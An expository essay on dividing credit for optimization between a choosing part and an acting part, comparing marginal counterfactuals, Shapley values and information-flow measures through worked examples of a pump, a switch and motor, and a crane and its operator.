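# Dividing credit for optimization between a part that chooses and a part that acts: Shapley values, counterfactuals and information flow

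## What is being divided, and the three kinds of rule for dividing it

Credit assignment for optimization is the problem of deciding how much of a result each part of a system brought about. The simplest such system has two parts. A *chooser*, such as a switch, a crane driver's hand on the control handle, or a password, uses little energy and determines which outcome occurs. An *effector*, such as a motor, a crane, or a data channel, makes the large physical or practical change. These roles are easy to recognize, but dividing credit between them is harder, because the driver decided where the load went and the crane lifted it.

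W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), gave the example of a crane driver in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). All the work the driver does on the handle goes into moving switchgear, and none of it directly raises the weight. Dividing credit by energy would therefore give the driver almost none. But without a driver the load would not end up on the right ship, so energy can't be the only basis for dividing credit.

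Three kinds of rule can divide the credit. A *marginal counterfactual* compares the whole system with the same system minus one part. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, averages what a part adds over every order in which the parts could be combined. An *information-flow scheme* credits a part by how much information it passes to the outcome or receives about the situation. No published work seems to apply all three to a chooser and an effector, so the calculations on such pairs, here and in later cases, are this report's own unless a source is named. Most are short enough to check by hand.

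### Optimization power

A division needs something to divide. The usual candidate is a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, set out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank everything that could have happened by preference. Then take the outcome that did happen, and ask how probable it was, with no optimizer around, that the outcome would be at least that good. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is the *optimization power*, in bits:

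OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes. Achieving the second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and −log₂(2/8) = 2. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because all eight are at least as good as it. A one-in-a-million result would score about 20 bits.

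Yudkowsky's simplest version counts the possible outcomes. The review replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which can be read as beliefs about what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. This distribution is the *baseline*. Critics dispute where it should come from, and the split of credit between a crane and its operator depends heavily on that choice.

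The amount of selection depends heavily on the set of alternatives. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) illustrates this with a telephone call. Ashby needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green, a one-bit selection. His secretary then looks up Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit selection. Both have selected the same plumber, but the secretary has exerted more than fifteen times as much selection as Ashby. Ashby counts this as amplification, because a one-bit choice has determined a 15.6-bit one.

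The measure uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Yudkowsky considers a person who forces a switch to the setting that saves the world rather than the one that destroys it. If both settings were equally likely by default, that person has exerted 1 bit of optimization, the same amount as for forcing on a desk lamp that was equally likely to be on or off. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines versions that use utilities (numbers for how strongly one prefers each outcome) and finds fault with each. Rescaling the utilities changes one version, and adding a terrible outcome with zero probability to the list changes another.

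The measure yields only one number for the whole system, which is a more awkward gap when dividing credit. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely goals, and asked what distinguished these from intelligence. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since one can buy a phone that clever engineers designed. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits of raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain.

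A comment on the 2023 review describes two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by the presser's preferences, and the other produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet on Yudkowsky's measure, pressing the first is evidence of vastly more optimization power. The chooser is the same in both cases, and only the effector, the machinery behind the button, differs. A single score for both together therefore doesn't determine how much credit the chooser should get.

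### Coalition values and the interaction term

To split the score, we need to know what the parts achieve separately. Write C for the chooser and E for the effector. The *coalition value* v(S) is the result achieved when only the parts in the set S are present, measured from the baseline. The three values that matter for a pair are v(C), v(E) and v(CE). The value of the empty set is 0, because nothing departs from the baseline when no parts are present. Values can be measured in bits or in other units, such as tonnes lifted or children vaccinated.

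When value is measured in bits, the empty set can score above 0, because an unoptimized system sometimes reaches a good outcome by luck. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the average optimization power of the outcomes it may lead to. If eight outcomes are equally likely by default, doing nothing scores about 1.09 bits. To give the empty set a value of 0, one can either subtract that figure from every coalition's score or fix a definite default outcome at the bottom of the ranking, where the score is 0. The two methods can assign different credits.

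In an invented example, a controller and a pump drain a flooded field. The controller alone can lower the water by 1 cm by opening a sluice gate at low tide. The pump alone, switching on and off at random, lowers it by 3 cm. Together they lower it by 10 cm. So v(C) = 1, v(E) = 3 and v(CE) = 10.

The chooser's marginal counterfactual is v(CE) − v(E), here 10 − 3 = 7 cm. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay on sharing credit among charities and donors, expresses it as the value of the world with the agent minus the value of the world without the agent. The same subtraction gives the pump 10 − 1 = 9 cm. The two credits add up to 16 cm, although the water fell by only 10 cm.

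For the Shapley value, imagine the parts arriving one at a time. If the controller arrives first, it adds v(C) = 1. If it arrives second, it finds the pump already there and adds v(CE) − v(E) = 7. There are only these two orders, so the average is

½ [v(C) + v(CE) − v(E)] = ½ (1 + 7) = 4 cm

and the pump gets ½ (3 + 9) = 6 cm. These do add up to 10. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value in just this way, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

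One quantity explains the gap between 16 and 10. Define the *interaction term* for two parts as

I = v(CE) − v(C) − v(E)

The interaction term, I, is what the pair achieves beyond the sum of what each part achieves alone. For the field it is 10 − 1 − 3 = 6 cm. Since v(CE) = v(C) + v(E) + I, the chooser's marginal counterfactual, v(CE) − v(E), equals v(C) + I, and the chooser's Shapley value is v(C) + I/2. The effector's formulas have the same form. A third, very simple rule credits each part with what it achieves alone.

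| Rule | Chooser's credit | Effector's credit | Sum of the credits | The field, in cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part alone | v(C) | v(E) | v(CE) − I | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Shapley value | v(C) + I/2 | v(E) + I/2 | v(CE) | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| Marginal counterfactual | v(C) + I | v(E) + I | v(CE) + I | 7 + 9 = 16 |

All three rules credit each part with what it achieves alone, and they differ only in how they assign the interaction term. Counterfactuals give the full term to each part, which counts it twice. The Shapley value gives half to each, and crediting parts only with what they achieve alone gives it to neither.

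With two parts, the counterfactuals therefore sum to the total plus I, which is too much when I is positive and too little when I is negative. Sempere's essay contains examples of both, and one where I is 0. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. Neither gift achieves anything alone, so I is 15, and the counterfactuals sum to 30. If they instead fund separate projects worth 10 units each, I is 0 and every rule in the table gives the same answer. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have sufficed. If calculus is worth 1, then I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the two counterfactuals sum to 0. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that paying everyone their marginal contribution is an old principle in economics, but that for any number of players the payments do not generally add up to the amount available.

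The 7 cm figure correctly measures how much wetter the field would be without the controller, which anyone deciding whether to repair the controller wants to know. It is a poor measure of the controller's share, though, because shares of 10 cm should add up to 10 cm.

If the two parts are *jointly necessary*, meaning that neither achieves anything without the other, then v(C) and v(E) are both 0 and I is the entire value. This leaves no portion of the value that all the rules assign to the same part.

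### Why the Shapley value halves the interaction term

Shapley justified splitting I equally by stating axioms that any acceptable division must satisfy and showing that only one formula satisfies them all. Hart's lecture notes, *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, list four axioms.

*Efficiency* requires the credits to add up to the value of the whole, v(CE). Some writers build this requirement into the task itself. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in their course slides *The Shapley Value*, ask for a division of the full payoff and then state the other three conditions. *Symmetry* requires equal credit for interchangeable parts, meaning parts that can be swapped for each other without changing the value of any coalition. In a pair, this means that the two parts get equal credit if v(C) = v(E). The *null player* axiom requires that a part which adds nothing to any coalition receive no credit.

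*Additivity* applies when the same parts do two tasks. If a controller and pump drain one field on Monday and another on Tuesday, each part's credit for both days must equal its credit for Monday plus its credit for Tuesday. Hart mentions an equivalent condition, that if one of two equally probable games will be played, a player's value beforehand is the average of its values in the two games.

For two parts, a short argument shows that only one division meets these demands. We can split the system into three imaginary pieces. The first has value v(C) whenever the chooser is present, whether or not the effector is. The second has value v(E) whenever the effector is present, whether or not the chooser is. The third has value I if both are present and 0 otherwise. Together, the pieces reproduce the original system, because their values add up to v(C) for the chooser alone, v(E) for the effector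 alone, and v(C) + v(E) + I, which is v(CE), for the pair.

Now divide each piece. Where the effector makes no difference it is a null player and gets 0, and efficiency then hands all of v(C) to the chooser. By the same reasoning all of v(E) goes to the effector. In the joint piece the parts are interchangeable, because either one alone achieves 0. Symmetry makes their credits equal, and efficiency makes them sum to I, so each gets I/2. Additivity puts the pieces back together, and the chooser's credit is

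v(C) + I/2 = ½ [v(C) + v(CE) − v(E)]

For the field, the pieces are 1 cm, 3 cm and 6 cm, and the credits are 1 + 3 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6. Hart's sketch of the general proof has the same structure, with one joint piece for every possible set of players. It leads to the formula that Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, writes out for n players:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S without i)]

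where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains player i. With n = 2 both weights are ½, and the formula collapses to the one above.

Shapley's 1953 paper had three axioms, because its version of efficiency already contained the null player condition. Sobolev's entry keeps this detail, which later summaries tend to omit. Shapley's efficiency axiom requires that whenever some set T accounts for all the value in the game, the members of T share exactly v(T). Adding an idle part to T leaves a set that still accounts for all the value, so the idle part's credit has to be 0. Sempere's essay claims that the null player property can be derived from the other three, which is true with Shapley's version of efficiency but not with the plain version. A rule that always splits v(CE) equally is efficient in the plain sense, symmetric and additive, yet it gives half the credit to a part that does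 nothing.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of the game in question. This largely answers the objection that the proof applies the axioms to all possible games when we only want to settle the credit for a single field. For a pair, subtracting the piece that only the chooser affects and the piece that only the effector affects from the whole system leaves the joint piece. The argument above used no other games.

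Hart singles out additivity as an axiom generally considered strong, but the Shapley value can be derived without it. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that both additivity and the null player axiom can be replaced by the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's marginal contributions. Another derivation, which Hart traces to Roger Myerson and to his own work with Andreu Mas-Colell, requires balance, meaning that player i would lose as much credit if j dropped out as j would lose if i dropped out. In the drainage case, the controller's credit would fall to 1 without the pump, and the pump's would fall to 3 without the controller. The two losses must be equal and the credits must sum to 10, so each loss is 3 and the credits are again 4 and 6. For a chooser and an effector, this is perhaps the most natural argument for equally splitting the gain from combining them, since it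 requires only that each part's credit depend equally on the other's presence.

Someone who holds that the controller did the optimizing and the pump merely pumped should resist symmetry. In dividing the joint piece, symmetry compares the parts only by their coalition values. It makes no difference that one part used a milliwatt and the other a megawatt, or that one of them determined which outcome came about. The objector therefore has to say either that coalition values leave out something relevant or that symmetry is the wrong requirement. Hart's survey mentions the weighted Shapley values, which become available without symmetry. For a pair, they divide I in some other fixed proportion, such as nine to one, but one then has to justify that proportion.

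Efficiency can be challenged too, by people who don't want shares. *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, by Dubey, Neyman and Weber, calls it a natural requirement when the aim is fair division, but not when the aim is to describe the prospects of playing a given role. The paper works out which rules remain without it. For two parts, if credits scale with the values and a part that always adds the same fixed amount receives that amount, the remaining rules give the chooser v(C) + wI and the effector v(E) + wI, for some number w. The credits then sum to v(CE) + (2w − 1)I. Setting w = 1 gives the marginal counterfactual, and w = 0 credits each part with what it does alone. Setting w = ½ gives the Shapley value, the only one of these rules whose credits sum to v(CE) for every pair. The marginal counterfactual and the Shapley value therefore differ only in w, and the choice between them depends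 on whether the credits must sum to v(CE).

### Entropy, mutual information and the third kind of rule

Information-flow schemes don't belong to this family, because they start from different data. They need two quantities from information theory.

The *entropy* of a variable is the average number of bits one learns on finding out its state. If state x has probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

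A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. A two-headed coin has 0 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains in X once you know Y:

MI(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in the next room and a friend calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call carries 1 bit about the coin. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, at random, each call leaves you with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the same as for the bent coin, so it carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the friend always shouts "heads", the call carries 0 bits. An accurate call about a two-headed coin also carries 0 bits, because the result was already certain. Mutual information is the same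 in both directions, and it can't exceed the entropy of either variable.

That ceiling sets these schemes apart. In a railway example, the points (the movable rails that steer a train onto one line or another) are the chooser and the locomotive is the effector. A signalman sends the daily train to Ashford on half the days and to Barton on the other half, and the locomotive always runs. The destination reveals the setting of the points exactly, so the points share 1 bit of information with the outcome. The locomotive has only one state, "running", so its entropy is 0 and its mutual information with anything is 0.

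The credit given to the points depends on the timetable, even if the machinery stays the same. If nine trains in ten go to Ashford, the points get 0.47 bits. If all of them do, the points get nothing, although setting them the other way would still send the train to the wrong place. Under this measure, the locomotive, which is the effector, gains credit by sometimes failing. If the timetable is even again but the locomotive fails to start on half the days, whichever way the points are set, the possible outcomes are Ashford, Barton and nowhere. Whether the train arrived anywhere reveals whether the locomotive started, so the locomotive gets 1 bit. The points get only 0.5 bits, because on half the days their setting doesn't affect the outcome. A locomotive that fails one day in a hundred gets 0.08 bits.

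The coalition values for a successful trip to Ashford don't change in any of these cases. The train arrives if the points and locomotive are both present, and doesn't if either is missing. Counterfactuals and Shapley values depend only on the coalition values, so they are the same for every timetable and every state of repair, whereas mutual information depends on how often each part takes each of its states. The timetable can still affect the coalition values if the baseline includes frequencies, for example if "without the points" means "with the points set at random, in their usual proportions". That choice of baseline is optional, but frequencies are part of the definition of an information-flow scheme.

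Optimization power and mutual information are both measured in bits, but only optimization power needs a preference ordering, because it counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Points that send every train to the wrong town have as much mutual information with the outcome as points that send every train to the right one. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sketches a way to connect the two measures. It replaces the surprise −log₂ p(x) in the definition of entropy with Yudkowsky's measure, then builds an analogue of mutual information on the same pattern. The comment gives formulas but no worked examples.

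Some schemes of this kind measure the information a part passes on to the outcome, while others measure the information it takes in about the situation. The latter distinguish a *sighted* policy, which depends on the state of the environment, from a *blind* one, which does not. Measures also give different results when two variables carry information about a third only in combination, as when the third is the exclusive-or of two bits.

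## A switch and a motor: two parts that are each useless alone

Suppose an electric motor has an on-off switch in its circuit. The switch alone turns nothing, and neither does the motor alone, because removing the switch leaves a gap in the circuit. If the finished job counts as 1 unit, then v(switch) = 0, v(motor) = 0 and v(both) = 1. The interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so all of the value lies in the one quantity that the rules treat differently.

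The marginal counterfactual gives each part 1 − 0 = 1, so the two credits sum to 2. The Shapley value gives each part ½, and crediting each part with what it does alone gives each 0. For the drained field, the rules all gave the pump more credit than the controller. Here they all give the two parts equal credit, but depending on the rule, each part gets all of the value, half of it or none of it.

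Game theorists call this a *unanimity game*, in which a set of players produces 1 unit if every member is present and nothing otherwise. The joint piece in the proof of the Shapley formula was a unanimity game multiplied by I. Whatever we decide about the switch and the motor therefore applies to the interaction term of any other pair.

### The information credit of a reliable motor

To compute the mutual information, suppose the switch is on half the time, at random, and the motor works with probability r, whatever the switch does. The shaft turns when the switch is on and the motor works, which happens with probability r/2. Write h(q) for the entropy of a variable that is in one of its two states with probability q. Then

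MI(switch; output) = h(r/2) − ½ h(r)

MI(motor; output) = h(r/2) − r

Both formulas start from the entropy of the output, h(r/2), and subtract the uncertainty that remains once you know the state of one part. If you know the switch is off, you know the shaft is still. If the switch is on, as it is half the time, the output depends on whether the motor works, so h(r) bits remain. If you know instead that the motor is broken, you also know the shaft is still. If the motor works, as it does a fraction r of the time, the output depends on the switch, so one bit remains.

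For comparison, the table's last column gives each part's Shapley value when v(both) is the chance that the shaft turns once someone has switched the motor on.

| The motor works | Entropy of the output (bits) | Switch's information (bits) | Motor's information (bits) | Shapley value of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 99% of the time | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
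| 50% of the time | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.250 |
| 10% of the time | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.050 |

The information credits need not add up to the total. The two parts' states together determine the output, so when the motor works half the time, they jointly carry all 0.81 bits of information about it. Each state alone carries 0.31 bits, which adds up to 0.62. You get the other 0.19 bits only by knowing both states at once.

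A perfectly reliable motor gets zero credit, like the locomotive that always ran, because learning that it works gives no information. A comparison with occasions when the motor was broken would show that it is necessary, but there are no such occasions. The zero reflects this lack of variation. It is not evidence that the motor contributed nothing, since the shaft would stop without it.

This makes the measure a strange way to reward parts. With the switch on half the time, the motor's credit peaks at 0.32 bits, when it works 40% of the time. Repairing the motor so that it always works cuts its credit to 0 but raises its Shapley value from 0.2 to 0.5. If instead the switch is always on and the motor works half the time, the motor gets 1 bit and the switch gets 0. In any pair of this kind with independent parts, the part that is less often ready to do its job gets more credit. The switch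 will often get more credit for that reason, not because it does the choosing.

Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute about genes. Genes are necessary for a trait, but so are many other molecules and cell structures, and the usual conclusion is that these causes are all on a par. C. Kenneth Waters argued that genes can sometimes have a privileged status because they are what actually differs between the individuals compared. *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, a critical comment on his proposal, treats it as an attempt to solve the old problem of distinguishing causes from background conditions. In a workshop where every motor works, the switches are what actually differs, so you can predict which shafts are turning by looking at the switches. But this comparison across the workshop doesn't divide the credit between switch and motor for a single turn of one shaft.

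### Listing the motor as several parts

A motor is itself made of windings, a rotor, a shaft, bearings and other parts. Suppose we count it as k parts, all necessary. The switch then adds 1 if it arrives last of the k + 1 parts and 0 otherwise. Every place in the order is equally likely, so the switch's Shapley value is 1/(k + 1). This is ½ if we count the motor as one part, ¼ if we count it as three, and 1/100 if we count it as ninety-nine.

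The switch's marginal counterfactual is still 1 however we list the other parts, because the shaft stops without the switch. Its mutual information with the output doesn't change either, since that depends only on the states of the switch and the output. Listing the switch itself as several parts raises its total Shapley value. With j parts for the switch and k for the motor, the switch's parts together get j/(j + k), so whoever writes the parts list can give the switch any fraction they like. Sempere's *Shapley values* has an example of the same dependence, in which a government is counted first as one agent and then as ten.

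The Shapley share changes because the credits have to add up to 1, so a newly listed player can only get credit at the expense of the others. A different formula wouldn't help, because van den Brink (2012) proves in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* that no rule satisfies all three of efficiency, the null player property and *collusion neutrality*. Collusion neutrality requires that two players' combined credit stay the same if they start acting as one.

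To see why, suppose a rule had all three properties, and the machine also had a brass nameplate that does nothing. The nameplate gets 0, the switch gets some share s, and the motor gets 1 − s. Now suppose the nameplate is interlocked with the motor, so that neither works without the other. All three parts are now necessary. The motor and the nameplate still get 1 − s between them, so the switch still gets s. Interlocking the nameplate with the switch instead would also make all three parts necessary, and by the same reasoning the motor would still get 1 − s. So when all three are necessary, the switch and the motor get all the credit and the nameplate gets 0. But the coalition values no longer distinguish the nameplate from the other two parts, so the same argument with the switch or the motor as the idle part would give that part 0. All three parts therefore get 0, which contradicts the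 requirement that their credits sum to 1.

One could instead give up the null player property. Van den Brink shows that if linearity (additivity, plus the condition that credits scale with the values) replaces it, the only rules left divide every total in proportions fixed beforehand. A nameplate assigned a tenth would get a tenth of the credit for every job, whether or not it did anything.

### Groups and weights

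Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 that we group the parts before dividing the credit. *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes his value as the Shapley value applied twice, first among the groups and then inside each group. If we put nine motor parts in one group and the switch in another, we have the two-part case again, and each group gets ½. To divide the motor's ½, we ask what each subset of its parts would get if the rest of the group were missing. An incomplete motor would get 0 and a complete one would get ½, so all nine parts are needed for that ½ and each gets 1/18. The switch gets ½ however many parts the motor has.

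Grouping the motor's nine parts cuts their combined credit from 9/10 to ½. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that on Owen's approach the players in a unanimity game would do better bargaining separately than joining forces, which is now called the Harsanyi paradox. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, removes the paradox for convex games, in which a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Unanimity games are convex. In his version, players keep their own "right to talk" when they join a group, so the division among groups weights each group by its size. The switch then has weight 1 against the motor's 9, and it gets 1/10, the same as without the grouping.

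So one way of handling groups gives the switch ½ and another gives it 1/10. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga supply axioms for both rules, but some of them stipulate how to share credit in a unanimity game, which for a switch and a motor assumes the answer. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) supports Owen's rule with different axioms. These concern groups in which every member of one is mutually dependent with every member of the other, meaning that neither adds anything without the other. The switch and the motor's parts fit this condition exactly, but this approach also takes the groups as given.

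We can also attach weights directly to the parts. In *On Weighted Shapley Values*, Kalai and Samet (1987) begin with two players who can earn one unit of profit together and nothing apart. They observe that an equal split may be unsuitable if one player must put in more effort or represents many more people. In a *weighted Shapley value*, the members of a unanimity game share the unit in proportion to their weights. If the switch has weight 1 and the motor has weight 3, they get ¼ and ¾.

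An equivalent account uses arrival orders. It fills the queue from the back, each time choosing among the remaining parts with probability proportional to their weights. The motor then comes last three times in four. The last part to arrive completes the machine, so the motor's average contribution is ¾.

Kalai and Samet replace symmetry with a *partnership* axiom. Partners are players who are powerless unless all of them are present, like the nine parts of the motor. The axiom requires them to take their share as one individual would, then divide it as they would divide that amount in a unanimity game of their own. We can therefore merge partners into a single part, with the sum of their weights, without changing anyone else's credit. If the whole motor has weight 1, the weights of its nine parts must add up to 1, and the switch gets ½ whether we list the motor as one part or nine. If each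 of the nine parts has weight 1, the motor has weight 9, and the switch gets 1/10 either way. The switch's credit now depends on the weights instead of the parts list.

The weights can also give all the credit to one part, since Kalai and Samet allow weights of zero. A part with weight 0 gets nothing from a joint piece that it shares with a part of positive weight. If the motor has weight 0, the switch gets the entire unit, as someone who thinks the switch did all the optimizing would want. The motor gets everything if the switch has weight 0 instead. Both divisions satisfy efficiency, additivity, the null player axiom, partnership and positivity, which forbids negative credits when adding parts never reduces the value.

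Kalai and Samet state that "no recommendation of the weights is implied by the axioms". They suggest looking to bargaining ability, patience or past experience, none of which a switch has. Nowak and Radzik (1995) characterize the weighted values with different axioms, but they also take the weights as given. Physics offers possible weights, but to choose one we must already have decided which part deserves the credit. Weighting by energy would give nearly all the credit to the motor, while weighting by entropy would give it all to the switch if the motor never fails.

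One theorem in Kalai and Samet's paper singles out equal weights without assuming symmetry. It adds a mirror image of the partnership axiom, which covers groups in which any one player has the same effect as the whole group. With three or more players, a rule that satisfies both versions and the other axioms (with positivity slightly strengthened) must be the ordinary Shapley value. With two players, any positive weights satisfy the axioms, so the theorem doesn't determine how to divide credit between one switch and one motor. If the motor is counted as nine parts, the theorem gives the switch and each part a tenth, so the division again depends on how the parts are counted.

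Size is a better basis for weighting groups of people than for weighting machines. Kalai and Samet show that if each player is a group whose members must all take part, weighting the groups by membership gives the same result as applying the ordinary Shapley value to the individuals. This is a good reason to give a large constituency more weight, because it has a definite number of people. A motor has no comparably definite number of parts, since a repair shop might count six and the manufacturer two hundred.

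Perhaps we can take the groups from the question, since someone who asks how to divide credit between a chooser and an effector has already sorted the parts by role. With two groups, Owen's value gives ½ to each, and this sorting by role seems the most defensible reason for preferring that figure. We still have to decide how to group everything else that the motor needs, such as the power supply. The switch gets ½ if the supply belongs to the effector and ⅓ if it counts as a third group.

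### Whether there is a true share to find

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argues in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that when causes interact to produce an individual event, assigning quantities to them is conceptually impossible. If two men both lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution, but if one man lays all the bricks and the other only mixes mortar, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. He considers it even more absurd to say how much of a plant's height is due to fertilizer and how much to water.

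Coalition values make his distinction precise. For the two bricklayers, I is 0, so every rule in the family credits each man with what he would have built alone. For the mixer and the bricklayer, I is the whole wall. Lewontin seems to be right about this case, because even all the coalition values together don't determine how to split I. No further experiment on the switch and the motor could settle the split either, because there are no other combinations of the two parts to try.

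Lewontin separates analyzing interacting causes from discriminating between alternative ones, and his argument doesn't affect the second. If the shaft fails to turn, an electrician may find that the motor has burnt out and the switch is fine, which is a fact about the machine. When the shaft does turn, both parts are working, so there is no similar fact about which one is responsible.

The philosopher Elliott Sober put the condition differently in 1988. He said that asking how much a cause contributes makes sense only if the causes are "commensurable in the way they produce their effects" (quoted in Northcott 2005, *Comparing apples with oranges*). A switch and a motor are not, because a switch closes a circuit and a motor converts current into torque. Northcott replies that commensurability is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing contributions.

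Two examples support Northcott. Suppose a sluice gate lowers the water in a field by 1 cm and a pump lowers it by 3 cm, and neither affects what the other achieves. They work in entirely different ways, but 1 cm and 3 cm are still good measures of what each contributed, so commensurability isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either. Alice and Bob each gave $1,000 to a project that needed $2,000. Their gifts are commensurable, but neither achieves anything alone, so the project's 15 units of good come entirely from the interaction. An equal split looks natural because the gifts are equal. If Alice had given $1,500 and Bob $500, we would have to choose between dividing the 15 units by dollars and dividing them equally because both gifts were necessary. The effects need to be additive, as Lewontin's own condition of independence suggests.

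Northcott's claim also concerns comparison, which requires less than assigning shares. The switch and the motor each make a difference of 1, so we can call them equally necessary without saying that each did half.

Lewontin also criticizes the usual substitute for shares, the *analysis of variance*, which measures how much of the variation in a result across a population is associated with variation in each cause. These amounts depend on the population. A gene may account for little variation because it barely affects the trait or because everyone in the population has the same version of it, and the analysis can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, a motor that never fails accounts for none of the variation in the result, even though the switch is useless without it.

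The resemblance to mutual information is close. Suppose the output is 1 when the shaft turns and 0 when it doesn't, and the switch is on half the time. If the motor always works, the switch accounts for all of the variance. If the motor works half the time, the variance is 3/16, split equally among the switch, the motor, and their interaction. Repairing the motor so that it always works removes a source of variation but raises the total variance from 3/16 to 1/4, and the output's entropy from 0.81 bits to 1. Lewontin warned of this, and took it as a sign that the method doesn't really separate the causes.

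He recommended studying the *norm of reaction*, a table that gives the resulting trait for each combination of genotype and environment. A list of coalition values is a similar table for combinations of parts. Counterfactuals and Shapley values both start from this table, so his objection to population-dependent measures doesn't apply to them. His first objection still applies to the Shapley value, which is meant to divide a single result.

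The Shapley value was originally meant to share out fairly a financial surplus that several producers had created together, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of how computer scientists explain the behaviour of systems. One can therefore argue that ½ is a convention for dividing credit rather than a measurement of a hidden quantity, and that the axioms are reasons for adopting that convention.

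This reply explains why the switch's share depends on the parts list. If the switch had a true share, listing the motor's components separately couldn't lower it from ½ to 1/10, since nothing in the machine has changed. A convention can depend on how the parts are listed, just as an equal division of a bill depends on how many people are at the table. But if the half came from a rule we chose, "the switch did half the optimizing" can't be a finding about the machine, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the figure as evidence.

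The same survey suggests a middle position, in which the exact number in a measure of responsibility may mean nothing by itself but can still be used to rank causes by relevance. This doesn't help much with the switch and the motor, because the ranking also depends on how the parts are listed. The two tie when each is listed as one part, but when the motor is listed as nine parts, the switch ties with each of those parts and ranks below the motor as a whole.

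A convention for dividing responsibility is most useful when somebody has to pay. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) is about how to divide responsibility between a tobacco company and an asbestos company when lung cancer patients both smoked and worked with asbestos. Where the cancer required both exposures, the paper assigns 50% to each company, which matches the Shapley split for a switch and a motor. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) separates the convention from the facts more explicitly. Nobody can observe which mechanism produced a particular patient's cancer, so its method averages over the possible mechanisms, weighting each by its probability given that the disease occurred. The analyst chooses a separate "apportionment rule" for splitting responsibility under each mechanism.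 Medical data are evidence about how probable it is that a cancer required both exposures, but a court could split responsibility for those cases 60–40 without contradicting the data.

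## A crane and its operator: how the unit and the baseline change the split

The switch and the motor each achieved nothing alone. A powered crane without its operator does slightly better, because random movements of the controls will occasionally put a load in the right place. This small chance of success makes the split of credit depend on the unit in which we measure success and on what we suppose happens when the operator is absent.

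Suppose a beam has to go into one particular slot of a rack with 1,024 slots. Without power, it can get there only if the wind swings it onto the rack and it then drops into the right slot. If each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or 2⁻¹⁰, the chance of success is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, whoever is at the controls. If the crane has power but is operated at random, the beam always lands in some slot, each equally likely, so the chance is 2⁻¹⁰. With power and a skilled operator, success is certain.

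We can score each coalition by the base-2 logarithm of its chance of success divided by the default chance:

v(S) = log₂ [P(success with S) / P(success by default)]

One bit is then a doubling of the chance. The last column of the table uses the plain increase in probability instead.

| Parts present | Chance of success | Value in bits | Value in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2⁻²⁰ | 0 | 0 |
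| Operator only | 2⁻²⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| Crane only (random operation) | 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 | 0.00098 |
| Both | 1 | 20 | 0.999999 |

The score in bits is a variant of Yudkowsky's measure, which scores outcomes rather than coalitions. Both give the whole system 20 bits, because it always succeeds, but they give the crane alone different scores.

In bits, the marginal counterfactuals are 20 − 10 = 10 for the operator and 20 − 0 = 20 for the crane. The interaction term is 10, so the Shapley value gives the operator 5 bits and the crane 15. We can think of the 20 bits as 10 for getting the beam onto the rack and 10 for getting it into the right slot. The crane can get the beam onto the rack alone, but getting it into the right slot takes both parts, so the Shapley value splits those 10 bits equally between them.

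Measured in probability, the Shapley value gives the operator 0.4995 and the crane 0.5005, almost half each. To see why the split differs between bits and probability, imagine 1,048,576 lifts. On average, one beam reaches its slot with neither part present, 1,024 do with the crane alone, and all of them do with both. Adding the crane multiplies the number of successes by 1,024, and so does then adding the operator, so each step is worth 10 bits. But the crane's step adds only 1,023 beams, while the operator's adds more than a million.

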